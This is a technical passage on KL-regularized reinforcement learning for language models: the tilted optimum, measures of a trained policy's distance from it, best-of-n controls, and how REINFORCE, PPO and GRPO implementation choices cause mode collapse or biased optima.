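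The theorem is correct, but a policy with full support can still put almost all its probability on one output. In the table of 100 outputs, π* at β = 0.001 has full support but gives its best output 99.995% of the probability. The same appendix notes that π* concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as β approaches zero. Any softmax policy also has full support, with or without a penalty, so full support is not evidence that a policy is varied rather than collapsed.

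A more useful guarantee comes from a bound on Z. Since Z is an average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference policy, it cannot exceed exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward. Therefore

π*(y) ≥ π_ref(y) exp(−(r_max − r(y))/β)

Rewards for the error-writing model of Juneja and colleagues range from −1 to 1. With the KL penalty alone, π* gives every output at least 13.5% of its reference probability at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the guaranteed minimum is about two billionths of that probability. Whether the penalty preserves variety therefore depends on the size of β relative to the spread of rewards. The bound applies only to π*, and a training run that does not reach π* can give an output a probability far below it.

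The entropy bonus changes the optimum as well. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with an entropy bonus of weight η, π* becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp(r(y)/(β+η))

The exponent on π_ref is now below 1, which brings the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs closer together. If η equals β, an output that was 2.2 times as probable as another with the same reward becomes about 1.5 times as probable. Differences in reward still have an exponential effect, so the optimum can be just as concentrated as before when β + η is small.

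### Rewards of 0 and 1

With a pass-or-fail reward, three short formulas describe π*. They need only one fact about the reference policy: its validity A1, the probability that its output earns the reward. Let λ = 1/β. The formula for π* multiplies the weight of every valid output by e^λ and leaves the invalid ones alone, so the validity of π* is

μ = A1 e^λ / (1 − A1 + A1 e^λ)

Solving for λ gives the strength needed to reach a chosen validity:

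λ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(A1/(1 − A1))

Each term on the right is a log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. The reward adds 1/β to the reference policy's log-odds of success.

The log-ratio log(π*/π_ref) equals log(μ/A1) on every valid output and log((1 − μ)/(1 − A1)) on every invalid one. Averaging it over π* gives the KL cost:

KL(π* || π_ref) = μ log(μ/A1) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − A1))

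Dymetman uses these formulas to argue that β is a poor way to state a goal. If we want 90% of outputs to be valid, the β we need depends heavily on how good the reference policy already is.

| Validity of the reference policy (A1) | λ for a validity of 0.9 | β | KL cost | Validity of π* at β = 0.228 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.10 | 0.110 | 5.89 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 4.39 | 0.228 | 1.76 | 90.0% |
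| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 98.8% |
| 0.9 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 99.9% |

β is infinite in the last row because the reference policy already meets the target and should not move. The last column uses one β for all four reference policies, and the optimum ranges from mostly invalid to almost entirely valid. Two experiments with the same β but different reference policies therefore have optima with different validities.

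Dymetman suggests choosing the target validity first, estimating A1 from a batch of reference outputs, and computing β from the two. This has to be done separately for each prompt. Suppose the reference policy succeeds 0.1% of the time on one prompt and 99.9% of the time on another. Its average validity is 50%, for which the formula with β = 0.5 predicts an optimal validity of 88%. The true optimum has a validity of 0.7% on the first prompt and 99.99% on the second, an average of about 50%. A training run that reached this optimum would stay at about 50% and look like a failure compared with the predicted 88%.

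### The limit as β approaches zero

As β shrinks, the validity of π* approaches 1 while the proportions among valid outputs stay the same. The limit is the filtered model, the reference policy conditioned on producing a valid output. It gives each valid output probability π_ref(y)/A1 and each invalid output probability zero. In the five-output example, the three rewarded outputs have probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 under the filtered model.

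Many other policies also produce only valid outputs. For any such policy q, the definition of KL gives

KL(q || π_ref) = KL(q || filtered model) − log A1

The last term is the same for every fully valid policy, so the filtered model is the one closest to the reference policy, at a KL divergence of −log A1. This value is also an upper bound on the KL divergence of π* from the reference policy, which rises towards −log A1 as β falls but never reaches it. A trained policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is above this bound cannot be the optimum for any positive β. In the five-output example the bound is 0.693, and the policy that always produces y1 has a KL divergence of 2.303, so it is not the optimum for any positive β.

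The direction of the KL divergence matters when we compare π* with its limit. On every valid output, π* equals μ times the filtered model's probability. The forward KL averages the log of the filtered model's probability divided by that of π*, over the filtered model's own outputs. All of those are valid, so

KL(filtered model || π*) = −log μ

This and the total variation distance both fall to zero as μ approaches 1. The total variation distance is 1 − μ, the probability that π* assigns to invalid outputs.

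The reverse KL, KL(π* || filtered model), is infinite at every positive β because π* sometimes produces invalid outputs, which have zero probability under the filtered model. It is infinite even with A1 = 0.5 and β = 0.1, where only about 5 in 100,000 outputs from π* are invalid and the forward KL is about 0.00005.

Rounding can hide this infinity in a program. At β = 0.001, the probability of an invalid output is around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. A program that skips zero-probability outputs would then report a reverse KL of zero. KL(π || filtered model) is also infinite for any softmax policy π, so it can't be used as a training objective for one.

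Setting β to exactly zero is different from letting it approach zero. At zero, every fully valid policy has a J of 1, including the one that always produces y1. At β = 0.01, the filtered model in the five-output example has a J of 0.993 and the always-y1 policy has 0.977. At β = 0.001, the filtered model's J is higher by only 0.0016, so sampling noise or a restricted policy class can easily lead training to a different valid policy.

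## Measuring the gap and finding its cause

After training, we have two lists of probabilities, one for the trained policy π and one for π*. We can measure the distance between them in several ways, and which of two policies is closer to π* can depend on the measure. We therefore need to know what each measure fails to capture before using it to look for a cause.

### What each measure detects

| Measure | Value at the optimum | What it can miss |
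|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in J | 0 | Large differences, when β is small |
| Reverse KL (averaged over outputs of π) | 0 | Outputs that π has almost stopped producing |
| Forward KL (averaged over outputs of π*) | 0 | Probability that π gives to bad outputs |
| Total variation distance | 0 | How rare a neglected output has become |
| Entropy of π | Entropy of π* | Which outputs hold the probability |
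| Slope of the log-ratio against reward | 1/β | Uneven treatment of equally rewarded outputs |

The shortfall in J is β times the reverse KL, so the two measures rank policies in the same order. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this also holds when the environment is random, if we compare the policy with the best policy under the true dynamics rather than with the tilted trajectories.

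In the five-output task at β = 0.5, π* gives y1 a probability of 0.176. Suppose a policy almost never produces y1 and shares the lost probability among the other outputs in proportion to their probabilities under π*. The reverse KL is then about 0.19, however rare y1 is, but the forward KL grows as y1 becomes rarer. It is about 2.0 if the policy produces y1 once in a million draws, and about 4.4 if once in a trillion. The total variation distance is 0.176 in both cases.

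Entropy alone is a poor measure of the distance from π*. Swapping the probabilities that π* gives to y2 and y4 leaves the entropy unchanged but lowers validity from 88% to 55%.

The slope of a plot of log-ratio against reward can help find errors in the reward or in β. At the optimum, the log-ratio equals r(y)/β plus a constant, so the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. If they lie on a line with a different slope, the policy is the tilted optimum for some other β. For example, a program that exponentiates a binary reward by mistake would give a slope 1.718 times the correct value.

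We also need to check how far the points scatter around the line, because a wrong policy can have nearly the right slope. The policy from the first section that splits its valid probability evenly has an average slope of 2.05, close to the correct value of 2, even though it produces y1 two-thirds more often than it should. An equivalent test is to compute r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for every output. At the optimum, this value is the same for all outputs and equals β log Z, which is 0.717 in this example.

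With a pass-or-fail reward, we can split the reverse KL into parts that have different remedies. Let m be the validity of π and μ the validity of π*. Then

KL(π || π*) = [m log(m/μ) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − μ))] + m D_valid + (1 − m) D_invalid

D_valid is the KL divergence between the two policies, both conditioned on a valid output, and D_invalid is the same for invalid outputs. The part in brackets measures the error in how often the policy produces a valid output, and D_valid measures the error in how it divides probability among the valid outputs.

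### Controls with a known distance

If we estimate a policy's probabilities by counting samples, even a perfect policy will appear to differ from π*. We can measure this noise by drawing the same number of exact samples from π*, using the filtering procedure from the first section. In the five-output task at β = 0.5, 100 exact samples give an average total variation distance of about 0.07, and 10,000 give about 0.007.

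The noise is much worse with more outputs. If π* is uniform over the 59,049 sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of three, most sequences never appear in 10,000 exact samples from π*, and the total variation distance between the sample frequencies and π* is about 0.84. A better method is to average log π(y) − log π*(y) over the policy's samples, using the policy's own probabilities, because every term is exactly zero for a perfect policy.

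Best-of-n sampling gives a second control, one that usually lies at a known distance from π*. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. When no two outputs have equal rewards, its probabilities have a simple formula, which *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* uses:

P(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Here F(y) is the probability that a reference output has reward at most r(y), and F⁻(y) is the probability that its reward is strictly less than r(y).

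*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses a three-output task that shows how different the two targets can be. The table gives the probabilities for best-of-4 and for the tilted optimum at β ≈ 0.336, where both have a KL divergence of about 0.42 from the reference policy.

| Output | Reward | π_ref | Best-of-4 | Tilted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.75 | 0.316 | 0.466 |
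| 2 | 0.164 | 0.20 | 0.498 | 0.193 |
| 3 | 0.820 | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.340 |

Best-of-4 uses only the ranking of the rewards. Output 2 is barely better than output 1, but it ranks higher, so best-of-4 produces it half the time. The average reward is 0.239 for best-of-4 and 0.318 for the tilted optimum. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the tilted optimum also maximizes the average reward when the KL divergence is capped instead of penalized, so no policy with this KL divergence can average more than 0.318. If we choose β to bring the tilted optimum as close as possible to best-of-4, the reverse KL is still 0.21, so a program that reports a much smaller distance has an error.

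Best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference policy needs to be computed exactly, because the formula many papers use, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.64 here instead of 0.42. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula's error can be arbitrarily large. The error grows without bound in the five-output task, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 but the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100.

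Pass-or-fail rewards are a special case. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it leaves the proportions among the valid outputs unchanged, and likewise among the invalid ones. It is therefore exactly a tilted optimum, with strength

λ = log[ (1 − (1 − A1)^n) / (A1 (1 − A1)^(n−1)) ]

where A1 is again the reference policy's validity. With A1 = 0.5 and n = 3, this is log 7, or β ≈ 0.514. A policy trained at that β should produce each output as often as best-of-3 does. The matching β depends on the prompt, however. For n = 4 it is 0.64 when the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.14 when it succeeds 90% of the time.

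With distinct rewards, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that best-of-n and the tilted optimum coincide only if the rewards of reference outputs follow a particular continuous distribution. A finite list of outputs can come close. If d equally likely words are numbered 1 to d and word i has reward ((n − 1)/β) log(i/d), as in the paper, the reverse KL from best-of-n to the tilted optimum shrinks roughly as 1/d². With four words and n = 4, the best-of-4 probabilities are 1/256, 15/256, 65/256 and 175/256, and the tilted ones are 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64. The reverse KL is 0.0075, so this example is a good test of whether the program measures small distances correctly.

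Soft best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference policy and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Its output distribution approaches π* as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the forward KL from π* is at most log(1 + C/n), where C is the variance of exp(r(y)/β) under the reference policy divided by its squared mean. In the five-output task at β = 0.5, C is 0.58.

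The paper also claims that the distance generally falls no faster than 1/n. Direct calculation on this task shows a much faster fall, from 0.328 at n = 1 to 0.0017 at n = 10 and about 0.00001 at n = 100. The paper's supporting formula, for a task with one good and one bad output, would give 0.58 at n = 1, where the true value is 0.328. The upper bound still holds, so soft best-of-n remains a sound control, but it needs a large n when the best output is rare because it can only choose from its n draws.

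### Two policies that the measures rank differently

Dymetman compares several candidate policies for the five-output task, and two of them show how much the choice of measure matters. The broad policy has probabilities (0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042). It keeps the proportions of the filtered model, the limit of π* as β approaches zero, but produces an invalid output 7% of the time. The narrow policy has probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01). It produces an invalid output only 2% of the time, but it produces y3 88% of the time.

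The table compares them at β = 0.05, where π* is practically the same as the filtered model.

| Measure | Broad policy | Narrow policy | π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| J | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.965 |
| Reverse KL | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Forward KL | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Average slope | 2.6 | 3.0 | 20 |

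By total variation distance, the narrow policy is nearly eight times as far from π* as the broad one, but it has the higher J. Writing out the difference in J shows why:

J(narrow) − J(broad) = (0.98 − 0.93) − β(1.223 − 0.441) = 0.05 − 0.782β

The numbers multiplied by β are the KL divergences of the two policies from the reference policy. The narrow policy has the larger divergence, but the extra penalty for this shrinks as β decreases, while its advantage in validity stays at 0.05. It therefore has the higher J whenever β is below 0.064 (λ above about 15.65).

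Splitting the reverse KL as above shows that almost all of the broad policy's 1.15 comes from its error in validity. Of the narrow policy's 0.93, 0.30 comes from validity and 0.63 from how it distributes probability among valid outputs. At a small β, a few percent of invalid outputs can increase the reverse KL more than a severe loss of variety does.

π* has a higher J than either policy, so the narrow policy is still not the optimum. Comparing the two matters only if something, such as a restricted policy class, keeps training from reaching π*.

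### A policy class that cannot contain π*

Dymetman tests this by training the bigram model on the 27-sequence task, where the first and last tokens must match but the model's last token depends only on the middle one. The gradients are exact, so sampling noise cannot cause a gap. Each run starts at or near the reference policy and takes 8,000 steps of size 0.1.

| λ | β | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
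|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

At λ = 5, three sequences have 97% of the probability, and at λ = 10 and above a single sequence has nearly all of it. The filtered model, by comparison, has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences that the trained policy almost never produces.

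The same bigram class contains policies much closer to the filtered model. Dymetman looked for the closest ones by forward KL and by total variation distance. Minimizing the forward KL is a convex problem for this class, so gradient descent finds the true minimum. The total variation result is the best from 200 random starts and may not be the true minimum.

| Bigram policy | Forward KL from the filtered model | Total variation distance | Validity |
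|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on J, large λ | about 6.3 | about 0.67 | nearly 1 |
| Lowest forward KL | about 1.0 | not reported | about 0.39 |
| Lowest total variation distance found | about 2.3 | about 0.37 | at least 0.63 |

(The last validity follows from the distance. The filtered model is never invalid, so a policy at a distance of 0.37 can be invalid at most 37% of the time.)

Dymetman treats these policies as evidence that the objective selects poorly, because the class contains a policy closer to the filtered model. But the policy with the lowest forward KL is valid only 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference policy's 35%, so it would be of little use to a developer who wants correct answers. Closeness to the filtered model and validity are separate goals, and a bigram model cannot fully achieve both.

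The restricted model class explains the collapse to three sequences. In a valid sequence the last token must equal the first, but in a bigram model the last token depends only on the middle one. A bigram model that always succeeds can therefore pair each middle token with only one first token. Since there are three possible middle tokens, it can produce at most three of the nine valid sequences. The policy had nearly narrowed to three at λ = 5, and this is a representation gap because no model in this class can reach full validity without narrowing that far.

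Narrowing from three sequences to one has a different cause. A bigram model can come as close as we like to a policy that writes only 000, 111 and 222, in the filtered model's proportions. That policy is just as valid as one that always writes 000 and is closer to the reference policy, so its J is higher at every β.

We can estimate the difference from Dymetman's figures. If a policy always writes 000, its total variation distance from the filtered model is one minus the filtered model's probability for 000. The reported distance is 0.67, so that probability is about 0.33. The three repeated-token sequences together have a probability of about 0.51. At small β, the reverse KL to π* is −log 0.33 ≈ 1.11 for the one-sequence policy and −log 0.51 ≈ 0.67 for the three-sequence policy. The restricted class therefore accounts for at most 0.67 of the 1.11, and at least 0.44 is an optimization gap.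 At λ = 100, the 0.44 gap changes J by only 0.004, which would be easy to overlook on a training curve.

Dymetman attributes the whole collapse to the restricted class, although the paper's general discussion distinguishes the two gaps. The runs on eight random reference policies also suggest that the last stage depends on how training went. At λ = 50 the average entropy is 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so at least one run must have kept much more variety than the single run shown above. The other results are consistent, with an average validity of 0.996, total variation distance of 0.70 and forward KL of 5.9.

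The experiment also shows why we should track more than one measure. As λ rises, the total variation distance from the filtered model falls until somewhere between λ = 2 and λ = 5 and then rises, while the forward KL rises throughout.

The reference policy starts at a total variation distance of about 0.65 from the filtered model, which is its probability of producing an invalid output. Training moves that probability to valid sequences, which reduces the distance even if it favors the wrong ones. At λ = 5 the three repeated-token sequences have 97% of the probability, compared with 51% under the filtered model, so the distance is between 0.46 and 0.49. After that, almost no invalid probability remains, and further concentration on 000 raises the distance to 0.67, so the collapsed policy is about as far from the filtered model as the reference policy was.

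The forward KL responds much earlier to the loss of the other six valid sequences. These sequences have a total probability of 0.49 under the filtered model, so the forward KL grows by about 0.49 × log 10 ≈ 1.1 each time the trained policy makes them ten times rarer. Their contribution to the total variation distance cannot exceed 0.49 / 2, or about 0.25. Someone who tracked only the total variation distance and stopped at λ = 5 would see an improvement, even though the policy had already dropped most of the valid sequences.

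These results come from one author and one very simple verifier, with three-token sequences. Dymetman makes the general argument that a small β pushes restricted models towards a few valid outputs, but describes it as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The argument relies on the observation that a model can memorize one valid output more easily than it can reproduce the whole filtered distribution. This is plausible for language models, but the experiment does not test it on them.

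### Collapse when the class contains π*

Dymetman also ran the experiment with a policy class in which the last token can depend on both earlier tokens. This class contains π*, so there is no representation gap. Training from the reference policy with exact gradients still collapsed at large λ. Starting from the solution for a moderate λ substantially reduced the collapse. The paper reports these results in a short remark without figures, so we cannot tell how large either effect was.

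The explanation offered is that the reward pushes the policy so strongly towards validity that it reaches a near-deterministic solution before the KL penalty can restore the proportions. We can work this out exactly for a policy with one logit per output. Under the exact gradient of J, the logit of output y changes at the rate

π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − J(π) ]

When β is very small, the bracket is the same for all valid outputs, but the factor π(y) makes the logits of common valid outputs rise faster than those of rare ones. The common ones therefore become even more common, although their reward is no higher.

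If we ignore the KL penalty, the equation has a simple solution. Each probability is a weight divided by the sum of the weights, and the weights start at the reference probabilities. As training goes on, the reciprocals of the valid weights all fall by the same amount. In the five-output task, they start at 10 for y1, 4.55 for y2 and 5.56 for y3. By the time validity reaches 99%, each has fallen by about 4.25, leaving 5.75, 0.30 and 1.31. At that point y2 holds 78% of the valid probability, compared with 44% in the filtered model, and further training takes its share towards 100%.

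A small KL penalty reverses this, but very slowly. The correction to an output's logit is proportional to β times the output's probability. At β = 0.01, y1 has a probability of about 0.04 when validity reaches 99%, so a step of size 0.1 removes about 0.004% of its error. After 8,000 steps most of the error would remain, but the run would look converged in a plot of J.

This also explains the benefit of starting from a moderate λ. In the five-output task, the optimum at λ = 5 is already 99.3% valid and has the correct proportions among its valid outputs. Raising λ from there can increase validity by less than one percentage point, so the reward can do little to distort the proportions.

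Natural-gradient ascent avoids the problem in another way, by rescaling each update according to how much it changes the distribution. With one logit per output, this removes the factor π(y), so each logit changes at a rate equal to the bracket alone. If training starts from the reference policy, the log-ratio stays proportional to the reward throughout, apart from an additive constant. The policy passes through the tilted optima for larger values of β on its way to the target optimum, and doesn't shift probability at any point from one valid output to another with the same reward.

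A larger experiment agrees with this analysis. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, needed to train policies towards a known tilted distribution, as part of a method for choosing which outputs human experts should label. They used tasks with 32, 128 or 512 outputs and counted a run as successful if its total variation distance from the exact target was below 0.01 after 2,048 updates. Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, used either exact gradients or gradients estimated from 256 samples per update. (The paper writes β for what we call λ.)

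| λ | Natural gradient | Adam, exact gradient | Adam, sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 486 of 486 | 486 of 486 | 486 of 486 |
| 2 | 486 of 486 | 486 of 486 | 459 of 486 |
| 6 | 486 of 486 | 270 of 486 | 81 of 486 |

The natural gradient reached the target in every run, so the policies could represent it. At λ = 6, Adam with exact gradients missed it in 216 runs, which is an optimization gap. Switching to sampled gradients reduced successes by another 189, which we can attribute to sampling error. A λ of 6 is large for some of these tasks because their rewards bring the exponent λr into the tens.

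Dandapanthula and colleagues fixed the step sizes in advance and did not tune them, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with a smaller step or more updates. The diagnosis would still hold, because a gap that better training removes is by definition an optimization gap. The natural gradient is much easier to compute with 512 outputs than for a full-size language model, and they say a version that scales to neural language models has yet to be demonstrated.

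### An order of tests

For a run that uses sampled gradients, the shortfall in J is the sum of these parts:

- the maximum of J minus the best J in the policy class, which is the representation gap;
- the best J in the class minus the J that exact gradients reach, which is the optimization gap;
- the J that exact gradients reach minus the J that sampled gradients reach, which is the effect of sampling error.

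Dividing each part by β expresses it as reverse KL. The last part can be negative, because noise sometimes helps a run escape a poor solution. To measure the parts, we can start with the simplest setup and change one thing at a time.

1. **Check the measuring code.** Compute J from its definition and from the identity, for π_ref, π* and best-of-n, and compare the distances with their known values. If any measure relies on counting outputs, draw the same number of exact samples from π* to find out how much of the distance is noise.

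2. **Train one logit per output with the exact natural gradient.** This policy can represent π* and should approach it steadily. If it does not, the reward, β or the gradient code is wrong. Plot the log-ratio against the reward. Scatter among equally rewarded outputs points to an error in the gradient or in π_ref. If the points lie on a line that is too shallow, train for longer. If the slope settles at a wrong value, check the scale of the reward and of β.

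3. **Fit the real policy class to π* directly.** Use the exact probabilities of π* and minimize the forward KL. If it falls to nearly zero, the class contains π* or something very close to it, and the representation gap is negligible. If a substantial distance remains in a model like the bigram, where the problem is convex, there is a representation gap. With a transformer the fit itself may have failed, so try other starting points and a larger network before blaming the class.

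4. **Maximize J with exact gradients from several starting points.** Use the reference policy, the solution for a larger β and the fitted policy from the previous test. If one run ends with a higher J than another, the lower one has an optimization gap of at least the difference. It is also worth constructing good policies by hand, as with the three repeated-token sequences, because a single better policy in the class is enough to prove the gap. If all the runs agree, the gap is probably small, but they may all have missed the same better policy.

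5. **Replace the exact gradient with a sampled one.** Keep the policy class, starting point, step size and number of steps the same, and repeat the run with several random seeds. The change in the final J is the effect of sampling. Then increase the batch size. If the runs approach the exact-gradient result, noise was the cause. If they settle somewhere else, the sampled gradient is biased, and the next place to look is the formula that the program uses to estimate it.

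## Running REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO with sampled outputs

Full-size training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs instead of summing over every output, and adds techniques to stabilize the estimate. Some of these techniques affect only the path training takes, while others change the final policy, so that it does not reach π* however long training runs. On a small task, we can start from the exact gradient, add one technique at a time and compare each result with π*.

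### Sampling without a KL penalty

With one logit per output, the average REINFORCE update is the exact gradient of the average reward. The logit of output i therefore changes at the rate π(i)a(i), where the advantage a(i) is the reward of i minus the policy's average reward. Subtracting the rates for two outputs gives

d/dt log(π(i)/π(j)) = π(i) a(i) − π(j) a(j)

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves this equation, although its abstract says the log-ratio changes linearly with the reward difference. That simpler rule, with rate r(i) − r(j), holds for the natural gradient. When two outputs have equal rewards, the ordinary gradient favors the more common one, as in the collapse under exact gradients, but only while worse outputs keep the two outputs' shared advantage above zero.

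With exact gradients, an output that takes an early lead can still lose it. Once one output dominates, the average reward is close to that output's own reward, so any better output has a positive advantage and eventually overtakes it. If every output has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the policy does not change. The paper's conclusion that an outcome with an early lead wins irreversibly, even if all rewards are equal, is therefore too strong for exact gradients.

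With sampled updates, the policy does move. If two outputs both earn a reward of 1 and start at 50% each, every draw pushes the log-ratio towards the drawn output. The pushes average to zero, so the log-ratio wanders at random and can end up favouring either output. It moves very slowly once one output is rare. With a step size of 0.1 and one draw per update, a small-step approximation gives about 600 updates on average before one of the outputs reaches 90%, and about 5,900 before one reaches 99%.

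A grid experiment in the same paper shows the effect of the starting point. Two end points earn equal rewards, but 35 paths lead to A and only 7 lead to B. The experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each output with others sampled for the same prompt, and added an entropy bonus. Early in training the policy reached both end points, but by the end it reached A nearly 100% of the time. An entropy bonus on whole paths would make all 42 paths equally likely at the optimum, so the policy would reach A 83% of the time. Entropy bonuses usually apply to single steps, so the true optimum may differ, but the larger number of paths to A does not by itself explain why the policy almost stopped reaching B.

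In a second grid with several high-reward regions, GRPO again settled on one region. In two dimensions, the paper reports a distance of 0.028 for GRPO and 0.003 for its own method, both measured from a distribution proportional to reward. That distribution is not the optimum of GRPO's objective, so these distances do not show how far GRPO was from π*.

### Why a baseline can matter

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found the same loss of variety in a larger task. They trained a one-layer transformer to write a path from a given start to a given target in a random graph with 100 nodes. The model learned first from example paths, then by policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise.

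Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, and its outputs then kept losing variety until 100 samples for a pair contained only one distinct path. Accuracy on new pairs fell at the same time.

Wang and colleagues prove that once the policy makes only valid choices, its distance from the uniform distribution over those choices, KL(uniform || π), can't shrink on average. Sampling moves the logits at random with no average drift, and because this distance is convex in the logits, such movement raises its average.

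The proof assumes that a valid path has reward 1 and that the program subtracts no baseline. With a baseline of 1, every update would be zero once all the sampled paths were valid, so the policy would stop losing variety. A baseline changes the noise in the updates but not the expected gradient. Where many policies have the same J, the expected gradient is zero and noise determines the final policy, so a baseline can affect which policy training reaches as well as the path it takes.

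A baseline also helps when there is a KL penalty. At π*, the penalized reward r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals β log Z for every output. If the baseline also equals β log Z, each sampled update is exactly zero and the policy stays at π*. Without a baseline, the sampled updates keep moving the policy even after it reaches π*.

For two outputs with equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, the same small-step approximation shows that sampling noise outweighs the KL penalty when β is less than half the step size. With a step size of 0.1, one draw per update and β = 0.01, the policy eventually gives one output a probability above 99% more than 90% of the time, although π* gives each output 50%. Averaging 64 draws per update lowers the threshold for β from 0.05 to about 0.0008.

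One common baseline is the average reward of the other outputs in the batch. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that including the output itself in the average multiplies the expected reward gradient by 1 − 1/G, where G is the batch size. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, its gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the only effect is slower training. If the penalty is a separate term, training moves towards the optimum for a larger β. With G = 4, that β is a third larger than the one we set.

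### The KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

The gradient of KL(π || π_ref) is the average, over the policy's outputs, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) times the gradient of log π(y). A program computes this correctly if it subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward and treats the result as a constant when differentiating. Many programs instead add an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiate it, which leaves out the effect of changing the policy on which outputs it produces.

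*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examines two estimates in both positions. K1 is the log-ratio. K3 is π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π), which is never negative and is less noisy. Both have the correct average, but only K1 in the reward has the correct expected gradient. We can confirm this on the five-output task by listing its outputs. The table gives the expected gradient of each KL term with respect to each logit when the policy is π* at β = 0.5. Training subtracts the penalty, so a positive number lowers that output's logit.

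| KL term | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 and y5 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.042 | 0.092 | 0.076 | −0.105 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.042 | 0.092 | 0.076 | −0.105 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.034 | −0.075 | −0.061 | 0.085 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.076 | 0.168 | 0.137 | −0.190 |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average, so the program trains without a penalty. K3 in the reward has the wrong sign here and pushes the policy further from the reference policy. K3 in the loss gives π(y) − π_ref(y), the gradient of the swapped penalty KL(π_ref || π). Training then moves towards that penalty's optimum, which has a validity of 81% instead of 88%.

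Shah and colleagues tested the estimates on short binary sequences, for which they could compute the exact gradient. With 1,000 sampled sequences in each of 200 trials, the bias stayed low only for K1 in the reward, and K3 in the reward had the largest bias. When they trained language models, using K3 in the reward led to collapse, and using K1 in the loss led to instability.

Sequences allow another mistake. An early token affects how much KL the later tokens will cost, so its update must include their log-ratios as well as its own. The program that Wang and colleagues used multiplies each token's gradient by that token's log-ratio alone. They show that wherever a next token keeps any probability, this probability settles in proportion to

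π_ref(a|s) exp(P(s′)/β)

where P(s′) is the trained policy's probability of success after adding the token. The correct formula has V(s′) in place of P(s′), and V(s′) also subtracts β times the KL still to come.

The difference is large in the earlier task of matching the first and last of three tokens, where the reference policy draws token 0 half the time. At β = 0.1, the policy matches more than 99.9% of the time whichever token comes first, so P barely distinguishes between first tokens, and token 0 still comes first 50% of the time. Under the correct optimum, token 0 comes first 65.8% of the time, because it is the most common last token under the reference policy and so matching it adds the least KL.

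Even with this penalty, the path-planning policies kept many distinct paths, but their training accuracy was lower. A larger β increased variety and lowered accuracy further. We would expect a similar tradeoff under π*, which keeps some probability on invalid outputs at every positive β. But Wang and colleagues did not compare their policies with π*, so we cannot tell how much the missing terms lowered accuracy.

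### Repeated updates and clipping

PPO reuses each batch, so its later updates use outputs from a slightly older policy. It therefore weights each output by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The advantages A(y), which include the KL penalty, stay fixed during these updates. Without clipping, the objective for the batch is Σ_y π(y)A(y), which is largest when all the probability is on the output with the highest advantage. Clipping or small steps must keep the policy from reaching that point.

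With exact advantages and the correct KL penalty in the reward, every advantage is zero at π*, so the clipped objective has zero gradient there and π* stays fixed. But a policy near π* can still overshoot it. Suppose validity in the five-output task has reached 86%, just below the optimal 88%. The valid outputs still have a positive advantage, and clipping removes an output's gradient only after its probability has risen by 20%. Raising all the valid outputs by 20% would bring their total to 103%, so the updates can push validity to nearly 100% before every valid output is clipped. The next batch pushes validity back down. Fewer updates per batch or smaller steps reduce this swing.

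Clipping also slows the growth of rare outputs. If an output's growth stops at the upper limit in each batch, it needs at least 47 batches to rise from 0.01% to 50%. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a related method that clips only the weights. In their setting, limiting the weights to between 1/ζ and ζ multiplies their bound on training time by ζ² but does not change the answer the policy learns.

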